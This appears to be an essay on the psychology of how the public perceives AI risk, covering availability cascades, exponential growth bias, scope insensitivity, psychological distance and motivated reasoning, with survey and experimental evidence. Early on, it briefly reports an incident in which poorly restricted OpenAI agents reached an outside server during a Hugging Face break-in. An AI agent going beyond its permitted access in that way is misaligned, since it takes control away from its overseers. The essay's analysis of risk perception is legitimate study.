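*Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (1999), by Timur Kuran and Sunstein, describes how individual reactions can reinforce one another and spread fear through a society. An event gets news coverage, and people who know little about the subject take other people's alarm as evidence of danger. Those who doubt it keep quiet so as not to seem callous. The fear then looks more widely shared than it is, which attracts more coverage and puts pressure on politicians to act. Activists, companies and journalists who benefit from this process can encourage it.

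One of Kuran and Sunstein's main examples was Love Canal, a neighbourhood in Niagara Falls, New York, next to buried chemical waste. After months of intense coverage in 1978, the government moved hundreds of families away, and in 1980 Congress passed a costly law on cleaning up such sites. Kuran and Sunstein argued that the evidence of harm to residents was much weaker than the public believed. They also acknowledged that a cascade can draw attention to a real problem that officials have neglected.

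The journalist Eoin Higgins thinks something similar happened after the Hugging Face break-in. In *Hugging Face and the pitfalls of AI narratives* (2026), he argues that commentators panicked because they accepted AI companies' stories about how powerful their agents were. In his view, OpenAI had failed to restrict the agents properly, and they followed a logical path to an outside server. His warning about relying on companies for the facts is fair, but poor restrictions do not make the incident harmless, since people who fear loss of control are partly afraid that companies will fail to restrict their systems. Judging by Quinnipiac's figures, any panic seems to have been mostly confined to people who follow AI closely.

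A cascade could also keep concern down. If people think talk of extinction sounds silly, as Rethink Priorities suggests some may, they will keep quiet about it, and others will take their silence to mean there is nothing to worry about.

Overreaction can cause deaths when people replace the technology they fear with something worse. After the 2011 accident at Fukushima in Japan, Germany sped up the closure of its nuclear plants and burned more fossil fuel as a result. Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha estimated in *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out* (2022) that the phase-out cost billions of euros a year, mostly because of deaths from air pollution. AI rules could do similar harm if they blocked safe medical uses without reducing the chance of a catastrophe.

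Slovic replies to this sort of criticism that experts who count deaths leave out things that matter. People may reasonably object more to a risk that others impose on them than to one they choose, or to a disaster that destroys a whole community than to the same number of deaths spread across a country. In *Fear of Democracy* (2006), Dan Kahan, Slovic and two colleagues argued directly against Sunstein that emotions often express people's values and don't just distort their calculations. Sunstein answered that people also get plain facts wrong, and that appealing to values doesn't make a false belief about a danger true.

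Both can be right, and the League of Women Voters results include examples of each. Members who knew that nuclear power killed few people in a normal year but still ranked it the greatest risk may have cared especially about catastrophes. Those who expected 100,000 deaths in a bad year were making a factual claim that engineers could check.

Sunstein and Slovic might interpret the same response to AI risk differently, Sunstein as an error and Slovic as an expression of values. Suppose someone opposes building a powerful AI system just as firmly at a 1 in 10,000 chance of catastrophe as at 1 in 100. This could be probability neglect, or the person may think that no company has the right to gamble with everyone's lives without their consent. An experiment could vary the probability and whether those affected had agreed to the risk, for instance through a referendum. If opposition fell sharply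 once people had agreed, consent was an important part of the objection. If it stayed the same regardless of probability or consent, probability neglect would be the more likely explanation.

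## Rapid growth, very large losses and distant events

People may respond too weakly to numbers other than probabilities. They may underestimate how quickly AI is improving, or care little more about eight billion deaths than about a million. They may also give less thought to a catastrophe because it seems far away. Researchers have studied all three tendencies, but mostly by asking about savings, viruses, birds and hypothetical disasters rather than AI.

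### Exponential growth bias

Exponential growth bias is the tendency to underestimate a quantity that multiplies by the same factor in every period. Suppose something doubles every four months. After two years it has doubled six times and is 64 times its original size. Someone who assumes it grows by the same amount every four months would expect it to be only 7 times its original size. The estimate is correct after four months and still close after eight (3 times, when the true figure is 4), so people get little early warning of the mistake.

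Wagenaar and Sagaria demonstrated the bias in *Misperception of Exponential Growth* (1975). In one experiment, participants saw a pollution index that had risen over five years from 3 to 7, 20, 55 and 148, and guessed its value five years later. The index had been growing by a factor of about 2.7 a year, which would take it to about 22,000. Ninety per cent of participants guessed less than half that figure, and two-thirds guessed less than a tenth of it.

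Wagenaar and Sagaria's participants expected growth to compound, but at far too low a rate. If a series follows the curve *y* = e^(*bx*), their guesses fitted a curve with the exponent *βbx*, where *β* was typically below 0.2, as Wagenaar and Timmers (1978) explain in *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data points*. Psychologists often say that people with this bias think in straight lines, which is slightly different. With *β* at 0.2, someone would expect a quantity that doubles every four months to grow only 2.3-fold in two years. A straight-line estimate would be 7-fold, which is closer to the correct answer of 64-fold.

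The error depends heavily on how the numbers are presented. It was much smaller when researchers turned a rising series into a falling one, such as land per person instead of people per square kilometre. About a quarter of participants then extrapolated number series correctly, according to *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth*. In an experiment with 227 students in Zurich, *Intuition and exponential growth* (2021) found a much smaller bias when students read a quantity's doubling time instead of its growth rate. *Anticipating trajectories of exponential growth* found that logarithmic charts, on which each doubling takes up the same height, also helped.

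AI researchers often report progress as doubling times and plot it on logarithmic charts, the forms that cause the least error. People who follow their work see progress presented this way, but most of the public sees no numbers.

### Correcting the error during the pandemic

Correcting the bias can change what people want governments to do. In *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing*, Lammers, Crusius and Gast (2020) ran three online studies with Americans in late March 2020, when known US cases were doubling about every three days. In the first study, participants guessed the number of cases on each of the previous five days. They guessed too high for the first three days and too low for the last two, so they underestimated growth over the period by 45.7%.

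In the next study, half of the participants first read three sentences explaining that many people wrongly assume steady growth and that cases were doubling every three days. Compared with the other half, their estimates curved upwards more and they supported social distancing more. But the warning could have had these effects simply by alarming them, since only they had read that cases were doubling.

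The last study avoids this problem. All participants learned the current number of cases and the doubling time, then predicted the number of cases 15 days later. Half of them first estimated the number after 3, 6, 9 and 12 days. Their final estimates were 173% higher than those of participants who went straight to day 15, and they were more supportive of distancing and a lockdown. Both groups had the same facts, so the difference came from estimating the growth in steps.

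Lammers and colleagues report that the increases in support were statistically significant, but they don't report how large the increases were. They measured support right after the exercise, so it is also unclear whether the increases lasted. They suspect that their corrections worked, where many earlier ones had failed, because the virus was in the news every day and threatened people personally. If they are right, a short lesson about AI might achieve less.

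### Forecasts of AI progress

Campaigners such as the Seismic Foundation use growth bias to explain why people underrate AI. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) suggests that AI "may be another example of humanity not understanding the exponential function". It calculates that capabilities doubling every seven months would grow more than 1,000-fold in six years, but it offers no evidence that anyone has misjudged this growth.

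Meikle (2018) tested the idea in *Unaware or Unaccepting*, a University of Utah doctoral dissertation. In September 2017, Meikle asked 213 Americans to estimate when computers would be able to do various tasks, including four that computers had already done. The median participant expected a computer to beat a professional poker player in 2020, though one had done so in 2017, and to identify types of cancer correctly in 2030, though one had done so in 2016. Between 5% and 15% said computers would never do these things.

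Meikle took this as support for growth bias, but it could just as well show that people hadn't read the news. Someone who had never heard of the poker match would give the same answer whether AI was improving exponentially or in a straight line. To separate ignorance from bias, a researcher would have to show people the past figures and ask them to continue the series. When Meikle did this with money in a bank at 50% interest a year, 98% of participants underestimated the balance after 20 years, and all of them did after 40.

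Another of Meikle's studies asked 388 people about the future, and contradicted the prediction. If growth bias makes the public slow to expect advanced AI, laypeople should give later dates than experts do. They mostly gave earlier ones:

| Milestone | Chance of reaching it | Laypeople (2017) | AI experts (earlier surveys) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI that can do most human jobs | 10% | 2021 | 2022 |
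| | 50% | 2040 | 2045 |
| | 90% | 2055 | 2075 |
| Passing a one-hour Turing test | 10% | 2020 | 2020 |
| | 50% | 2030 | 2040 |
| | 90% | 2050 | 2075 |

(A computer passes a Turing test if a person who exchanges typed messages with it can't tell that it is a computer.) The comparison is not quite fair, because the experts had answered several years earlier and laypeople had since seen AI improve. The experts may also have underestimated the pace of progress. Even so, the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that the public is unusually bad at recognizing AI's growth. In the German survey by Brauner and colleagues, however, experts thought most AI developments were more likely within ten years than the public did.

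Only one of the studies varied the growth rate of AI itself. Meikle told 909 people that computers would take over or help with 50,000 American jobs by 2018, and that the number would then grow each year by a fixed amount, by 10% or by 50%. Participants rated how far they agreed that computers would reach essentially all jobs by a date supposedly derived from that rate. Agreement averaged 3.99 out of 7 when the growth was a fixed amount and the date was 4516, and 3.63 when the growth was 50% and the date was 2055. Growth bias could explain this drop, but so could ordinary caution about a claim that should come true within decades rather than millennia. The 2055 date was also wrong, since 50% growth would cover all 125 million jobs by about 2038.

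Meikle and Bryan Bonner later published two experiments as *Unaware and Unaccepting*. The University of Kansas' *People underestimate AI capabilities due to 'exponential growth bias,' study finds* (2024) presents them as showing that growth bias makes people underestimate AI. The dissertation supports a weaker conclusion, that people misjudge compound growth and that many did not know what AI could already do.

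Forecasters have also underestimated AI progress. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes a contest in which they expected the best score on MMLU, a test of knowledge across many subjects, to rise from 44% to 57.1%, but it reached 67.5%. In a later round, AI experts underestimated the result by even more than the forecasters did. These errors resemble growth bias, but a test score can't grow exponentially for long because it can't exceed 100%. The forecasters may simply not have foreseen better training methods. Experts also don't always guess too low. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* checked predictions about 32 milestones that 352 AI researchers had made six years before ChatGPT, and judged their overall forecast "just right".

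### Trends that slow down

Expecting growth to slow is often sensible. Bacteria run out of food and epidemics run out of people to infect, so many trends that begin exponentially later level off, forming an S-curve. In laboratory experiments, the correct answer is whatever the formula gives, but real growth may stop following the formula. If US coronavirus cases had kept doubling every three days from the 200,000 recorded at the end of March 2020, every American would have caught the virus by early May. The recorded total by then was about 1.1 million, partly because people had stayed at home. A forecast that assumed continued doubling would have been too high by a factor of 300.

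AI researchers disagree about whether AI capabilities are growing along an exponential curve or an S-curve. METR measures how long a skilled person needs for the hardest tasks that an AI system completes half of the time, and found that this length had doubled about every seven months since 2019. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) fitted an S-curve to METR's figures for 15 leading models and placed its steepest point in June 2025, which would mean that growth had already begun to slow. METR had fitted the logarithms of the task lengths, which gives a doubling from one minute to two as much weight as a doubling from one hour to two. The paper fitted its S-curve to the lengths themselves, so the newest models, which had the longest task lengths, dominated the fit.

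In a more detailed model, Ge and colleagues treated AI capability as the product of two S-curves, one for basic language models and one for later training them to reason step by step. Such a product can look exponential for years, as each new technique takes over from the last, and it levels off only if new techniques stop arriving. They acknowledged that continued exponential growth was also plausible. AI progress has not levelled off since their paper appeared in February 2026.

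The Foundation for American Innovation's *Empiricists vs Extrapolators* calls the paper an amusing case of "exponential blindness". That seems unfair, even if the forecast was poor. A person with growth bias accepts that something will keep doubling but miscalculates the total. Ge and colleagues had worked out what exponential growth implied and argued that it might not continue. A wrong forecast about AI is evidence of growth bias only if the forecaster expected the doubling to continue.

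A related bias fits AI better in some ways. *Acceleration Neglect in Trend Extrapolations* (2024) found, in experiments on subjects such as carbon emissions, that people give less thought to how much unexpected events can speed up a trend than to how much they can slow it down. If people think about AI this way, they will more readily imagine a chip shortage or a failed method than AI systems that speed up AI research.

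A system that can manage tasks twice as long is not necessarily twice as dangerous, and researchers might use some of its extra ability to make AI safer. People who learned to extrapolate correctly could therefore expect much more capable AI and still disagree about whether to regulate it.

### Scope insensitivity

Scope insensitivity is a failure to care more about a problem when it is much larger. The standard example is a 1993 study by William Desvousges and colleagues. They asked different groups how much their households would pay for nets to keep 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 birds a year from drowning in uncovered ponds of waste oil. The average answers were $80, $78 and $88, so people would pay only about 10% more to save 100 times as many birds.

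Daniel Kahneman and colleagues thought participants pictured a single exhausted bird with oil on its feathers, and that their feelings about that image determined how much they would pay. Another explanation is that people pay for the satisfaction of supporting a good cause, which doesn't depend much on the number of birds. In either case, a catastrophe that kills everyone might cause little more alarm than one that kills a million people, because nobody can picture eight billion deaths. Andrew Critch's *Cognitive Biases Contributing to AI X-risk* lists scope insensitivity among the biases that could make AI developers careless.

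Economists who use such surveys objected that the question was badly designed. Participants also read that the share of the bird population that would die was "much less than 1%", "less than 1%" or "about 2%". A reader who cared about the survival of the species could reasonably treat all three as small. Exxon had funded the work after the Exxon Valdez oil spill, when courts might have used similar surveys to set the damages the company owed. Richard Carson reviewed more than 30 other studies in *Contingent Valuation Surveys and Tests of Insensitivity to Scope* (1997) and found that in most of them people offered more for larger benefits.

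Even when people offer more, the increase may be too small. *Behavioral Attenuation* (Enke, Graeber and colleagues, 2024) reports 30 experiments on economic decisions. Where there was a correct answer, people's decisions always responded too weakly to the quantities that mattered. In nearly all of the experiments, people who were less sure of their decision also responded less. The same may happen with AI risk, about which most people are very unsure. Weak responses would make people care too little about the largest catastrophes and too much about the smallest.

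There is no agreed amount that a person should pay to save each bird or human life. A household with $500 to spare can't offer 100 times $80, so its offers can't keep rising in proportion to the number saved. Governments have larger budgets and make many such choices, so it is harder for them to defend spending the same on a small danger as on one 100 times worse.

### Is extinction uniquely bad?

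Schubert, Caviola and Faber looked at the largest possible loss in *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (2019), the study behind the finding on cognitive reflection and extinction. In their version of Parfit's puzzle, the first step is from no catastrophe to one that kills 80% of people, and the last step is from there to extinction. Parfit, whose own example was a nuclear war that kills 99%, had argued that the last step is much the worse, because it also destroys every future generation. Most participants disagreed. The share who thought that the step to extinction was the greater loss depended on what they read:

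| Version of the question | Thought the last step was worse |
|---|---|
| Standard version | 23% |
| Zebras die instead of humans | 44% |
| People become sterile instead of dying | 47% |
| Reminder to consider the long-term future | 50% |
| The surviving humans go on to build a utopia | 77% |

The standard answer, that the loss of the first 80% of humanity is greater than the loss of the remaining 20%, isn't scope insensitivity. The first loss involves four times as many deaths, so participants who chose this answer were responding to the numbers, but they counted only the people alive at the time.

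The reminder pointed out that humanity could recover from losing 80% of its members but not from losing all of them. Participants could have worked this out themselves, but the reminder more than doubled the share who found extinction uniquely bad. Many apparently hadn't thought about future generations until someone mentioned them. Half still didn't find extinction uniquely bad after the reminder. It would be wrong to call them biased, because philosophers disagree about whether it is bad for people never to be born, and measurement can't settle that question.

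The utopia version changed the facts as well as what people were thinking about, so the jump to 77% shows that people care how good the future would be. Someone who expects a miserable future could reasonably think extinction would be a smaller loss.

None of this shows how likely people think an AI catastrophe is, or how much they would do to prevent one. Participants in the research overwhelmingly agreed that human extinction should be prevented, but a person can believe that without giving any weight to people who don't exist yet, because the deaths of the eight billion people alive now would be enough reason to prevent it.

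### Dividing money between risks

Most people don't expect that choosing between extinction risks involves multiplying the chances of surviving each one. Suppose humanity faces two independent dangers, with a 0.9 chance of surviving one and a 0.5 chance of surviving the other. The chance of surviving both is 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45. If a project could add 0.1 to either chance, raising the 0.9 would bring the chance of surviving both to 1.0 × 0.5 = 0.50, while raising the 0.5 would bring it to 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54. The project does more good against the greater danger because protection against one danger helps only if humanity survives the other, and humanity is more likely to survive the lesser one.

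Spending on the greater of two existential risks can raise the overall chance of survival more, even when it reduces that risk by far fewer percentage points. *People make suboptimal decisions about existential risks* (Elga, Zhu and Griffiths, 2025) gives an example in which the chances of surviving the two risks are 4% and 40%. Raising the 4% to 9% makes the chance of surviving both 3.6%, while raising the 40% to 80% makes it only 3.2%.

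They also worked out the best way to divide a budget among risks. Let *s* be the chance of surviving a risk and *a* the amount the whole budget would add to that chance. The next dollar should go to the risk with the lowest ratio *s*/*a*, because it raises the overall chance of survival most there. Spending on that risk raises *s*, and so raises the ratio. Once the ratio matches the next-lowest one, the two risks should share the money, and so on until the budget runs out. A risk with a high enough ratio should get nothing.

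Across two experiments, 2,072 Americans played the director of an organisation with $100 million to divide between three risks. Each participant solved six of 120 problems. They divided the money too evenly. They gave about 80% of the ideal weight to how much the money could reduce each risk, but only about a quarter of the ideal weight to the chance of survival (0.97 against 3.63 in the fitted model). They therefore underfunded the most dangerous risks.

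Simpler wording did not help. In one version, participants read how much the money would raise the chance of avoiding each disaster, instead of how much it would reduce the risk. In another, they also saw the factor by which spending the whole budget would multiply each chance, which is nearly the answer. Both groups divided the money much as before, and 59% of those who saw the factor failed an attention check, compared with about 35% in the original version. Elga and colleagues suggest showing people complete spending plans, each labelled with how much it would reduce the total risk, so that nobody has to multiply.

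These experiments come closer than most to showing an error about existential risk, because the task has a correct answer. But they used random survival chances, often very low, and the size of the mistake depends on those chances. Suppose the chance of surviving AI is 97%, as the median AI expert in the 2022 tournament thought, and the chance of surviving some other danger is 99%. Adding one percentage point to the first makes the chance of surviving both 97.02%, and adding it to the second makes it 97.00%, so someone who ignored the multiplication would lose at most 0.02 percentage points.

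The bias would matter a great deal to someone who thinks AI is more likely than not to kill everyone. That person should concentrate money on AI, even if it buys less safety there than elsewhere, but would probably spread it too widely. If another danger were the deadliest, the same bias would lead people to spend too much on AI.

The participants were also members of the public spending imaginary money against unnamed disasters. Officials might do better, though nobody has yet given them the task. Real projects usually have diminishing returns, so officials have a better reason to spread their money across them than Elga's participants had.

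### Psychological distance

An event is psychologically distant if it seems removed from a person's own life here and now. In *Construal-Level Theory of Psychological Distance* (2010), Yaacov Trope and Nira Liberman distinguish distance in time, in place, between people and in likelihood. They argue that people think about distant events more abstractly. For example, a person might think of wet carpets when expecting a flood next week, but of climate policy when considering one in 2080. An AI catastrophe may seem distant in time and likelihood, even though it would affect people everywhere.

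Elke Weber made a related argument about global warming in *Experience-Based and Description-Based Perceptions of Long-Term Risk* (2006). She argued that people feel much more strongly about risks they have lived through than about risks they have only read about. Few people had noticed climate change in their own lives, so they understood the warnings without feeling the alarm that usually makes people act.

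People also learn too little about rare events from experience. In a 2004 experiment by Weber, Ralph Hertwig and colleagues, participants chose between a certain loss of 3 points and a 10% chance of losing 32. When they read the odds, 64% took the certain loss, but only 28% did when they learned the odds by trying both options for as long as they liked. Many had seen the large loss rarely or never, so the gamble looked safe. Many people have used AI for years without it causing a catastrophe, and this might reassure them more than it should, whatever the true risk is.

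Data centers are one way to test whether people react more strongly to AI when it is nearby. Jones (2026), in *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area*, reports a Gallup poll published in May in which 71% of Americans opposed building one in their local area, 48% strongly. Far more people oppose a nearby data center than name technology as the country's most important problem, as psychological distance predicts.

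However, only the question about data centers named its subject. When Quinnipiac asked directly about AI and human survival, 73% were concerned, about as many as opposed the data center. Direct questions therefore found about as much concern about the distant danger as about the nearby one.

Opponents also have ordinary reasons. Half of the opponents Gallup asked mentioned data centers' use of resources, including 18% who named water and 18% who named energy. Another 16% mentioned pollution, including noise, and about a fifth mentioned costs such as higher utility bills. Most of the remaining answers were about concerns with AI itself. A resident who expects more noise and a higher electricity bill can oppose a data center without being biased. People object to other large projects nearby for similar reasons, and 53% opposed a local nuclear plant in the same poll.

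The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* (2026) reports that opposition to local data centers rose from 49% in February and March to 61% in June and July, while the share of people who expected AI to harm the country hardly changed, going from 42% to 39%. (Opposition was lower than in Gallup's figures partly because respondents could say that they neither supported nor opposed the data centers.) Heavy users of AI were much less pessimistic than non-users about its effect on the country, but they were nearly as likely to oppose a local data center (60% against 64%). Opposition to data centers is evidently a poor measure of how worried people are about AI.

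Residents can also do more about a data center than about AI catastrophe. A few dozen people at a planning meeting may stop a data center, but a single voter has almost no influence on whether companies build dangerous AI. By Downs's reasoning, it makes sense for residents to spend an evening at the meeting even if they worry more about AI catastrophe.

Distance could still add to these reasons. It could even make people overreact to a data center, if they care more about a slightly higher bill than about much greater harm to strangers. To find out, researchers could describe a data center to residents, keeping its noise, water use and effect on bills the same, but tell some that it would serve AI and others that it would store hospital records. They could also vary whether these effects fell on the residents' own town or on one 500 miles away. If people objected less to the distant data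 center, they would be showing a preference for their own town, which most people would not consider an error. If they also thought the same noise was quieter or the same bill was smaller when it affected someone else, distance would be distorting their judgement.

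## Avoiding uncomfortable conclusions

People may play down AI risk because they would rather not believe in it. This would be motivated reasoning, in which the conclusion a person wants to reach steers their thinking. In *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (1990), the psychologist Ziva Kunda argued that people can rarely believe whatever they like, because they also want to feel objective and so need a justification that would convince a neutral observer. Their wishes affect which facts they recall and how hard they look for flaws, but if they can't find a decent justification, they accept the unwelcome conclusion.

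In one of Kunda's experiments, students read an article claiming that caffeine put women at risk of a disease. Women who consumed a lot of caffeine found the article less convincing than women who consumed little. Men showed no such difference, so heavy consumers weren't harder to convince in general. Among women, the difference appeared only when the disease sounded serious.

AI risk offers many opportunities for this kind of reasoning. Superforecasters gave a low estimate of the chance of extinction and AI experts gave a higher one, and a neutral observer might accept either. Someone who wants reassurance can cite the superforecasters, while someone who has warned about AI for years can cite the experts.

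People can avoid an uncomfortable conclusion in several ways, and these predict different things about AI:

| Form | What the person does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Information avoidance | Chooses not to learn something free and useful because it may be unpleasant | An accountant skips an article on whether AI will replace accountants |
| Optimism bias | Accepts the danger but expects to be spared | A programmer expects mass layoffs of other programmers |
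| Solution aversion | Doubts a problem because of its proposed remedy | An opponent of regulation decides that AI is harmless |
| System trust | Relies on authorities so as not to have to learn | A voter assumes that government experts have AI under control |
| Terror management | Pushes away reminders of death | A guest changes the subject when someone mentions extinction |

### Information avoidance

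In *Information Avoidance* (2017), Russell Golman, David Hagmann and George Loewenstein count a choice as avoidance only if people know that the information exists and would turn it down even if it took no money or time to get. This excludes voters who don't study AI because it would take too much time, a choice known as rational ignorance.

Ananda Ganguly and Joshua Tasoff measured information avoidance in *Fantasy and Dread* (2017) by offering students tests for two herpes viruses. Most students accepted each test, but about 5% gave up $10 to avoid the one for the type that usually causes cold sores, and about 16% did so for the more dreaded type, which usually causes genital herpes. The results could have helped carriers protect their partners.

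Nobody appears to have run a similar experiment on AI. The closest evidence concerns news in general. In the Reuters Institute's *Digital News Report 2025*, a survey of dozens of countries, 40% of people said they sometimes or often avoided the news. Of these, 39% said they did so because it put them in a bad mood, which fits information avoidance. Another reason, given by 20%, was that they could do nothing with the information, which is closer to rational ignorance.

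Researchers could test for avoidance directly by offering some workers a free estimate of how much of their own job AI could do, and offering others an estimate for a stranger's job. If more people refused the estimate for their own job, they would probably be avoiding bad news. The same method could show whether people who are already alarmed about AI avoid reassuring evidence, such as a report that a new system passed its safety tests.

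### Optimism bias and workers' own jobs

In *Unrealistic Optimism About Future Life Events* (1980), Neil Weinstein asked 258 students to compare their chances of experiencing 42 events with their classmates' chances. On average, they put their chance of being fired from a job 32% below their classmates' and their chance of developing a drinking problem 58% below. Students in a class can't, on average, be less at risk than their classmates, so as a group they seemed too optimistic.

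Adam Harris and Ulrike Hahn argued in 2011 that such results can arise without bias. Suppose a misfortune will strike one student in 50 and everyone knows who it will be. The other 49 correctly rate their risk as below average. To balance their answers, the unlucky student would have to answer "50 times the average", an option questionnaires rarely include. Optimism bias is therefore hard to demonstrate for rare events, though the problem is smaller for common ones.

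American workers seem to show the same optimism about AI. Saad (2026), in *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology*, reports a Gallup poll in which 27% of workers worried that technology could make their job obsolete, up seven points in a year. Far more Americans expect job losses in general, according to Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*. The Quinnipiac University Poll asked about both in March 2026:

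| Question | Who answered | Answer | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will AI lead to more or fewer US jobs over the next 20 years? | All adults | 71% fewer | Pew Research Center |
| Will AI increase or decrease job opportunities? | All adults | 70% decrease | Quinnipiac University Poll |
| Are you concerned that AI may make your job obsolete? | Employed adults | 30% very or somewhat | Quinnipiac University Poll |
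| Do you worry that technology could make your job obsolete? | Workers | 27% yes | Saad |

Tamilla Triantoro, a business professor at Quinnipiac, commented that people seem more willing to predict a tougher job market than to picture themselves losing out in it. But someone can be right to expect both that there will be fewer jobs and that they will keep their own. If AI were to remove 10% of jobs over 20 years, for example, everyone could correctly predict fewer jobs, and nine in ten workers could still expect to keep theirs.

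Jobs can also disappear without anyone being fired. A 20% fall in jobs over 20 years is about 1.1% a year. If careers last 40 years, about 2.5% of workers retire each year, so employers could make the cut by not replacing some retirees. The losers would be young people who never get hired. A survey of workers leaves out those still looking for a first job. Members of Generation Z, born from 1997 to 2008, were the most pessimistic group in Quinnipiac's March poll, with 81% expecting fewer opportunities.

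The questions also differ in timing. Pew asked about the next two decades, and most workers who are now 50 will have retired by the end of that period. *More Americans Fear Technology Could Take Their Jobs, Gallup Finds* (Ford, 2026) describes the workers Gallup surveyed as worried that technology will "soon" make their jobs obsolete. A worker can reasonably expect large job losses by 2046 and still feel safe in their own job until 2030.

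In a Pew survey reported in Aaron Smith's *Public Predictions for the Future of Workforce Automation* (2016), 65% of Americans expected that within 50 years robots and computers would do much of the work people do now. Yet 80% of workers expected their own job to still exist in its current form by then. These figures are hard to reconcile if "much" means half of all work, but not if it means a fifth.

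Even a clear contradiction would not show which answer was wrong. Workers know which parts of their own job would be hard to automate, but they may underestimate the difficulty of other people's jobs. They could be right about themselves and too pessimistic about everyone else. Pollsters could measure the contradiction better by asking workers for the percentage chance that AI will eliminate their own job within ten years, and for the percentage of all workers who will lose their jobs to AI in that time. In a representative sample, the average answers to the two questions should be equal.

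Berkowitz (2026), in *Americans expect a jobless AI boom*, sees a similar gap between what people think AI will do collectively and what they think it will do to them individually. In an October survey of more than 7,300 adults, respondents who thought AI would speed up economic growth outnumbered those who disagreed by 10 points, but those who thought it would create more jobs were outnumbered by 30 points. The number of jobs in the country is also a collective outcome, though, and an economy can grow while employment falls, so these answers are not inconsistent and do not show optimism.

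Any optimism workers have about their own jobs can weaken. Between April 2025 and March 2026, the share of people expecting fewer job opportunities rose from 56% to 70% in Quinnipiac's polls, and the share of employed people concerned about their own job rose from 21% to 30%. Optimism about oneself also poorly explains indifference to extinction, because extinction would spare nobody. A person who felt safe would have to believe that extinction won't happen at all. That belief may be mistaken, but it is different from expecting to fare better than other people.

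### Solution aversion

Some people may doubt a problem because they dislike what others want to do about it. Troy Campbell and Aaron Kay called this solution aversion in a 2014 paper of the same name. Participants read a forecast that temperatures would rise by 3.2°F this century, along with a policy response based on either government regulation or the free market. Among Republicans, 55% agreed with the forecast when they read about the free-market policy, but only 22% did when they read about regulation. Democrats' agreement hardly depended on the policy.

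The effect also appeared on the left. In another of Campbell and Kay's studies, more liberal participants played down the problem of violent home break-ins when the proposed remedy was looser gun laws. This effect differs from reasoning in defence of one's group, because a person could dislike a remedy for purely private reasons, such as its cost.

The bias lies in letting one's opinion of a remedy change one's estimate of the danger. A person can oppose regulation, or think it would do more harm than the danger itself, without making this error. Even Campbell and Kay's result may be partly due to something else. Republicans who saw a forecast paired with regulation may have discounted the forecast because they inferred that it came from people they had reason to distrust.

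Solution aversion is unlikely to explain why the general public does so little about AI, because the public likes the usual remedies. In September, 91% of Americans told the Quinnipiac University Poll that establishing guardrails for AI systems was important, including 74% who called it very important. Solution aversion is a more plausible explanation for inaction by people whom the rules would hurt, such as investors in AI companies or researchers who would have to stop their experiments. Someone who already wants to restrain big technology companies might make the opposite error and believe in AI catastrophe too readily, because that belief would justify the restraint.

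No experiment seems to have tested whether people find an estimate of AI risk less credible when they dislike the policy proposed in response. A simple one would give everyone the same estimate, followed by a proposal for either a worldwide halt to AI development or a package of voluntary security standards, and ask how credible the estimate was.

### Trusting the authorities

In *On the Perpetuation of Ignorance* (2012), Steven Shepherd and Aaron Kay proposed that people who feel ignorant about a complicated problem may avoid information about it. They argued that feeling ignorant makes people feel dependent on the government. Depending on an authority they can't trust would be frightening, so they trust it more, and then avoid information that might undermine that trust. In one experiment, 58 Canadians read either a simple or a complicated description of the economy during the recession.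 Those who read the complicated one felt more helpless, trusted the government more to manage the economy and wanted to learn less about the subject.

The experiment was small, and it is natural to want to read less about something after struggling with a hard text. But the idea seems to fit AI, because few subjects make people feel so ignorant. *The difficult psychology of existential risk*, by the campaign group PauseAI, lists the belief that "there are smart people in charge" among the reasons people reject warnings. PauseAI wants governments to pause the development of the most powerful AI systems.

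Most Americans distrust the leaders of AI companies and doubt that the government can regulate AI. In March, 74% told the Quinnipiac University Poll that the government was doing too little to regulate it. Shepherd and Kay's theory could still be partly right, since ignorance might raise trust from very low to low. But trust can't be the main reason Americans pay so little attention to AI if most of them don't trust anyone in charge of it.

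Quinnipiac's March figures allow a rough check of whether people who feel ignorant are calmer. As the theory predicts, 31% of those who said they knew hardly anything about AI were very concerned, compared with 50% of those who said they knew a great deal. However, the less informed group was also far less excited about AI (12% against 44%), which suggests that many of them had no strong feelings about it either way. Lack of interest would explain both differences, while trust in authority would explain only the lower concern.

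### Terror management theory

Jeff Greenberg, Tom Pyszczynski and Sheldon Solomon developed terror management theory in the 1980s, drawing on Ernest Becker's book *The Denial of Death* (1973). According to the theory, people manage their fear of death by believing in something that will outlast them, such as a religion or a nation, and by feeling valuable within it. A reminder of death should therefore make them first push the thought away and later defend their beliefs more strongly.

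In the best-known experiment, which Abram Rosenblatt and colleagues reported in *Evidence for Terror Management Theory* (1989), 22 municipal judges set bail for an imaginary woman accused of prostitution. Judges who had first answered questions about their own death set bail at an average of $455, compared with an average of $50 for the others. The researchers concluded that thinking about death had made judges harsher towards someone who broke moral rules.

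Many Labs 4, a replication project led by Richard Klein, repeated a 1994 experiment. American participants wrote about either death or something else, then rated the writers of two essays, one praising the United States and one criticising it. Reminders of death were expected to increase the preference for the writer who praised the country. The project found no such effect across 17 laboratories and 1,550 participants, whether or not the original researchers had advised on the design.

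Armand Chatard, Gilad Hirschberger and Pyszczynski replied that some laboratories had recruited fewer people than planned and that the effect appeared in the others. Julia Haaf and colleagues then analysed the data in many ways, including the one the critics preferred, and most of the results still counted against an effect. The 1994 finding may have been a fluke, or it may depend on conditions that nobody has identified.

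Many Labs 4 tested how people defend their beliefs some minutes after a reminder of death. It did not test whether they reject a frightening message as soon as they see it. Campaigners who use terror management theory to explain why people ignore the risk of extinction from AI rely mostly on this immediate rejection. The failed replication is a reason to trust the theory less, but it did not directly test their explanation.

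### Denial as an explanation for indifference

According to PauseAI, most people first respond to talk of AI extinction with "a mix of ridicule, denial and disbelief". It argues that the warnings clash with beliefs people hold dear, such as that technology is easy to control and that their children will grow old. To relieve the discomfort, it says, people look for other reasons why scientists are worried, such as that AI companies are paying them or that they belong to a cult. Writers on AI safety forums give similar accounts, often about researchers and managers whose careers depend on AI being safe.

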